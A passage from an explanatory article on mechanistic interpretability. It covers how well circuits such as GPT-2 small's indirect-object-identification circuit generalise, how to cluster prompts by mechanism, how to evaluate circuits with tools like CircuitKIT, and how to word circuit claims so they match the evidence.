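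They then used Wang and colleagues' method to search for a circuit on each kind of altered prompt. Both circuits contained the same 26 heads as the original circuit. They also had more edges than the original's 110, with 10 added when "Mary" occurs twice and 20 when it occurs three times. The added edges carry information about the extra mentions. The two circuits recovered about 77% and 78% of the model's logit difference.

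The larger circuits don't fully explain how the model selects which repeated name to discard. One previous token head attends mostly to whichever name came first in the prompt, and the model does better when that name is the recipient. The researchers think this head is important to the selection but have not worked out the details.

### How both findings can hold

Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, while uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found that it fails on sentences from its own task. Both can be right, because the same heads can matter on many kinds of prompt but not be enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on every sentence.

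The two papers also measured different things. The study of altered prompts averaged over 200 sentences of each kind and compared only two names. That average can stay high even if the circuit outputs the giver's name on a few sentences. The worst-case search examined single sentences and the whole output. It also took its replacement signals from individual prompts, and these can favor a wrong answer in a way that averaged signals don't.

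"The circuit generalises" can also be a claim about the circuit's heads, its edges or the rule it implements. On the altered prompts, the list of heads still applied, but the list of edges needed additions, and the rule "discard the repeated name" no longer determined an answer. A researcher should therefore state which of the three they mean.

Later results suggest that automatically found circuits generalise less well. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao compared seven pairs of IOI versions in GPT-2 small, such as sentences with two people and sentences with three. They searched for a circuit on each version and tested it on the other. In six pairs, only one of the two circuits worked on both versions, and in the seventh, neither did.

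### A circuit for two tasks at once

A circuit can score well on a varied set of prompts even if the model handles them in different ways. Rai, Geva and Yao tested this by searching for a single circuit on an even mixture of addition and entity binding prompts. In entity binding, a prompt lists objects and the box each one is in, and the model has to name the object in a given box. The table gives faithfulness in Llama 3.1 8B for circuits with 5% of the model's edges.

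| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit found for each task fails on the other, so the two tasks apparently use different mechanisms. Yet the circuit from the mixture does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit, because the search combined the two mechanisms. Of the mixture circuit's edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% are in neither. This combination could not be detected from the score.

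This happens because search methods average each edge's importance over all the prompts. Suppose an edge scores 0.8 on every addition prompt and 0 on every entity-binding prompt. Its average over the mixture is 0.4, so it ranks well above an edge that scores 0.1 on everything. The top of the ranking therefore fills with edges specific to one task or the other. The circuit's size probably matters too, because 5% of Llama's roughly one million edges is about 50,000, which is enough to hold both mechanisms. A much smaller circuit might have left one out.

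### Versions of the same task

Nobody would mix addition with boxes by accident, but one task may also involve several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao wrote 32 versions of four tasks that change the wording, the complexity or the subject matter while keeping the rule the same. They found a circuit for each version with EAP-IG and tested it on other versions. If $f(C_i, D_j)$ is the faithfulness of version $i$'s circuit on version $j$'s prompts, the shortfall is

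$$f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

A shortfall counted as a failure only when it was larger than chance differences between test prompts could explain. The table covers 136 pairs of versions across GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
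| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The totals mostly reflect entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so we can't infer from them how often circuits transfer in general. Every pair transferred both ways for repeated sequences, but only three of 21 did for IOI.

One-way transfer can happen when one version of a task needs everything the other needs and more. In Llama, for example, a circuit found mainly on sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but the reverse didn't hold. One-way transfer can also happen when two mechanisms partly overlap. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the best evidence for different mechanisms within a task.

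One large failure was in Qwen, where a circuit found on prompts that ask about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts but only 0.27 on prompts that ask about the eighth. Transfer and the overlap between the circuits' edges generally decreased as the positions moved further apart. Someone who tested only questions about the first object could therefore report a highly faithful "entity-binding circuit" without noticing that it mostly fails at the end of the list.

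Transfer has to be tested directly, because comparing two circuits' edges does not reliably predict it. The median edge overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way. The circuits for different word-frequency bands also looked different but worked about equally well on each other's prompts.

### Sorting the prompts before the search

Rai, Geva and Yao propose grouping prompts by mechanism before searching for circuits. Their method has four steps:

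1. Estimate how much each edge contributes on each prompt.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total, and mark every edge as in or out.
3. Compress these long lists to 20 numbers per prompt and sort the prompts into clusters with similar numbers.
4. Search for a circuit in each cluster separately.

When the researchers mixed prompts from different tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task, although the method had no task labels. The method also separated the versions in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. In four of those pairs, the clusters' circuits clearly worked on different versions. Circuits from random groups of prompts did so in two.

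For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently more informative than random groups. Within a task, the researchers also set the number of clusters to the known number of versions, which made the clustering easier. When the method selected the number automatically on a mixture of IOI and repeated sequences in GPT-2, it produced seven clusters, and those for repeated sequences combined different versions.

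The clusters group prompts whose estimated edge contributions look alike. They don't prove that a model has separate mechanisms, because the estimates may contain errors and a different way of compressing or clustering the lists could group the prompts differently. The researchers therefore treat each cluster as a hypothesis and test its circuit on held-out prompts.

Even if a cluster is correct, a reader can't tell from "prompts in cluster 3" which new prompts the circuit covers unless somebody can describe what the prompts in that cluster have in common. Assigning new prompts to clusters is still an open problem.

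### The whole training distribution

Some researchers have tried to explain parts of a model on all the text it was trained to predict. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did this for single weights in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They did not start from a task because a component may do one job on the prompts a researcher picked and another on other text.

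For each weight, the researchers find the inputs on which removing it changes the model's predictions. A language model writes a short description of those inputs, and the researchers check the description on held-out text. A weight counts as interpretable only if the description also holds on that text.

In two transformers whose weights are mostly zero, 12–31% of weights passed, a higher share than in two ordinary transformers. Another abstract of what appears to be the same study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17–35% of nonzero weights for the sparse models and 5–9% for the ordinary ones. The exact share evidently depends on how strictly one judges a description.

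These explanations have a very wide scope but explain much less than a circuit does. A description such as "matters after an opening bracket" specifies when a weight is important, but not what it contributes or how it works with other weights to produce an answer. Even in the sparse models, most weights had no description that passed. An attribution graph, by contrast, shows many steps of a computation, but only on a single prompt.

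### Matching the wording to the evidence

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability papers often claim more than their experiments support. It uses Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", which has three rungs. The first, association, covers whether two things occur together. The second, intervention, covers what happens on average when someone changes one of them. The third, counterfactuals, covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one.

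Joshi and colleagues place circuit discovery on the middle rung of Pearl's causal ladder, which concerns interventions. An ablation shows that changing these parts, in this way, changes the model's behaviour on the tested prompts. Papers tend to make the stronger claim that the circuit is what produces the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state exactly which quantity they are estimating, which interventions they used, and which rival hypotheses would have given the same results.

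Counterfactual questions are easier to test for neural networks than in most sciences. A researcher can rerun a model on the same prompt with one signal changed, whereas a doctor can't give the same patient two alternative treatments on the same day. But the rerun can't establish that the signal represents "the repeated name" and nothing else, or that the result would hold on another prompt.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, divide the steps more finely, drawing on the history of neuroscience. They distinguish information that is present in a network from information that the network uses, and evidence that a component matters from evidence of what it does. Knowing what each component does is also not enough to show how the components depend on one another. In zebra finches, for example, temporarily silencing one brain region stops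 the bird singing at once, but the singing recovers after a permanent lesion to the same region. The temporary silencing had also disrupted other regions, which made the silenced region seem to do more than it does.

Applied to IOI, these distinctions suggest wording like this:

| Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier can read the repeated name from a head's output | "This head's output contains the repeated name" | "The model uses this head to detect repetition" |
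| Ablating some heads lowers the logit difference | "On these prompts, this ablation of these heads weakens the preference for the right name" | "These heads are the IOI mechanism" |
| The preference survives when everything else is ablated | "These heads are enough on these prompts under this ablation" | "The model uses only these heads" |
| Changing a position signal changes the answer as predicted | "On these prompts, later heads use this signal as a position" | "This signal always stands for position" |

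Hu and colleagues also recommend testing which parts of an explanation stay the same as conditions change. They cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm can remain fairly stable across training and model size while the components that carry it out change. On the altered IOI prompts, in contrast, the heads were more stable than the algorithm. A claim that a circuit generalizes should therefore include a test of whatever is said to generalize, whether that is a list of heads or an algorithm.

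### Six checks in one toolkit

Researchers are more likely to report such tests if they are easy to run. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library from the company Lexsi Labs that runs six checks with one command.

| Check | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Causal patching | Faithfulness when everything outside the circuit carries signals from an altered prompt |
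| Ablation | Faithfulness when zeros or averages replace everything outside the circuit |
| Stability | How far circuits from different samples of prompts share parts and rank them alike |
| Robustness | The circuit's score on reworded or otherwise changed prompts, divided by its score on the originals |
| Baselines | How far the circuit beats random circuits, and circuits chosen by the size of their weights, at equal size |
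| Generalisation | The circuit's score on a related task, divided by its score on its own task |

An optional seventh check measures whether an intervention based on the circuit, such as deleting its least important parts, has a consistent effect across repeated searches. The library can report results for several ablations side by side and marks a faithfulness score as invalid when the model barely distinguishes the clean prompt from the altered one.

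The generalisation check can mislead because by default it compares the circuit's raw scores on the two tasks and leaves out the full model. For IOI prompts in which "Mary" appears three times, the figures from Nainani and colleagues would give 3.17/3.12, or 1.02, which looks like perfect transfer even though the circuit's logit difference on those prompts was 2.6 times the model's. Dividing the two faithfulness scores instead gives 2.59/0.90, or about 2.9, which reveals the problem only if the reader knows that the ideal value is 1 and that higher isn't better.

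All six checks also average over prompts. None of them searches for the prompts on which the circuit does worst, so a researcher would have to add that test.

### What a claim should disclose

A reader should be able to find the following in any paper that presents a circuit:

- The task, including what counts as a right answer.
- The inputs, with the templates, word lists and prompt lengths, and whether the researchers dropped prompts that the model gets wrong.
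- The units, such as heads or neurons, the token positions at which they belong to the circuit, and any parts of the model that ran untouched.
- The ablation, with the prompts that supplied the replacement values and the other choices that define the test.
- The metric, how the researchers averaged it, and the scores of the full model and the empty circuit.
- The size, as a number of nodes and edges and as a share of the model.
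- The spread across prompts, a high percentile with its sample size, and the worst prompts found.
- Results on held-out prompts of the same kind, and separately on other forms of the task, including the forms on which the circuit failed.
- The rivals tried, such as repeated searches, smaller circuits, random circuits and other accounts of what the parts do.

Most of this fits in one table. Researchers can never complete the list of inputs on which the circuit fails, because somebody can always write a new kind of prompt. But they can list the kinds they tried, so that readers don't mistake an untested kind for one that the circuit handles.

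### Rewriting the IOI claim

"GPT-2 small uses this circuit for IOI" is short, but each part of it claims too much. "Uses" suggests that the model works this way whenever it does the task. "This circuit" suggests that there is only one, and "IOI" could cover any sentence in which one person gives something to another. A version for an abstract could be:

> In GPT-2 small, 26 attention heads are enough to preserve most of the model's average preference for the recipient's name over the giver's on sentences from 15 templates when the other heads are mean-ablated.

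The full claim needs a paragraph:

> We tested 26 attention heads of GPT-2 small, each at specified token positions, on sentences from 15 templates in which only the giver's name repeats. We replaced the other heads' outputs with their averages over similar sentences with three different names, and left the MLP blocks running. The circuit kept 87% of the model's average logit difference between the two names, but the match varies widely between sentences. When the replacement outputs come from single sentences instead, the circuit sometimes predicts the giver's name. If the recipient's name repeats as well, the same heads still matter, but the circuit favors the recipient's name by a larger logit difference than the model does unless we add edges for the extra mentions. A circuit with half as many heads matches the model's average about as well. Knocking out certain combinations of heads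 affects our circuit and the model very differently, so the circuit doesn't reliably predict the effects of arbitrary knockouts.
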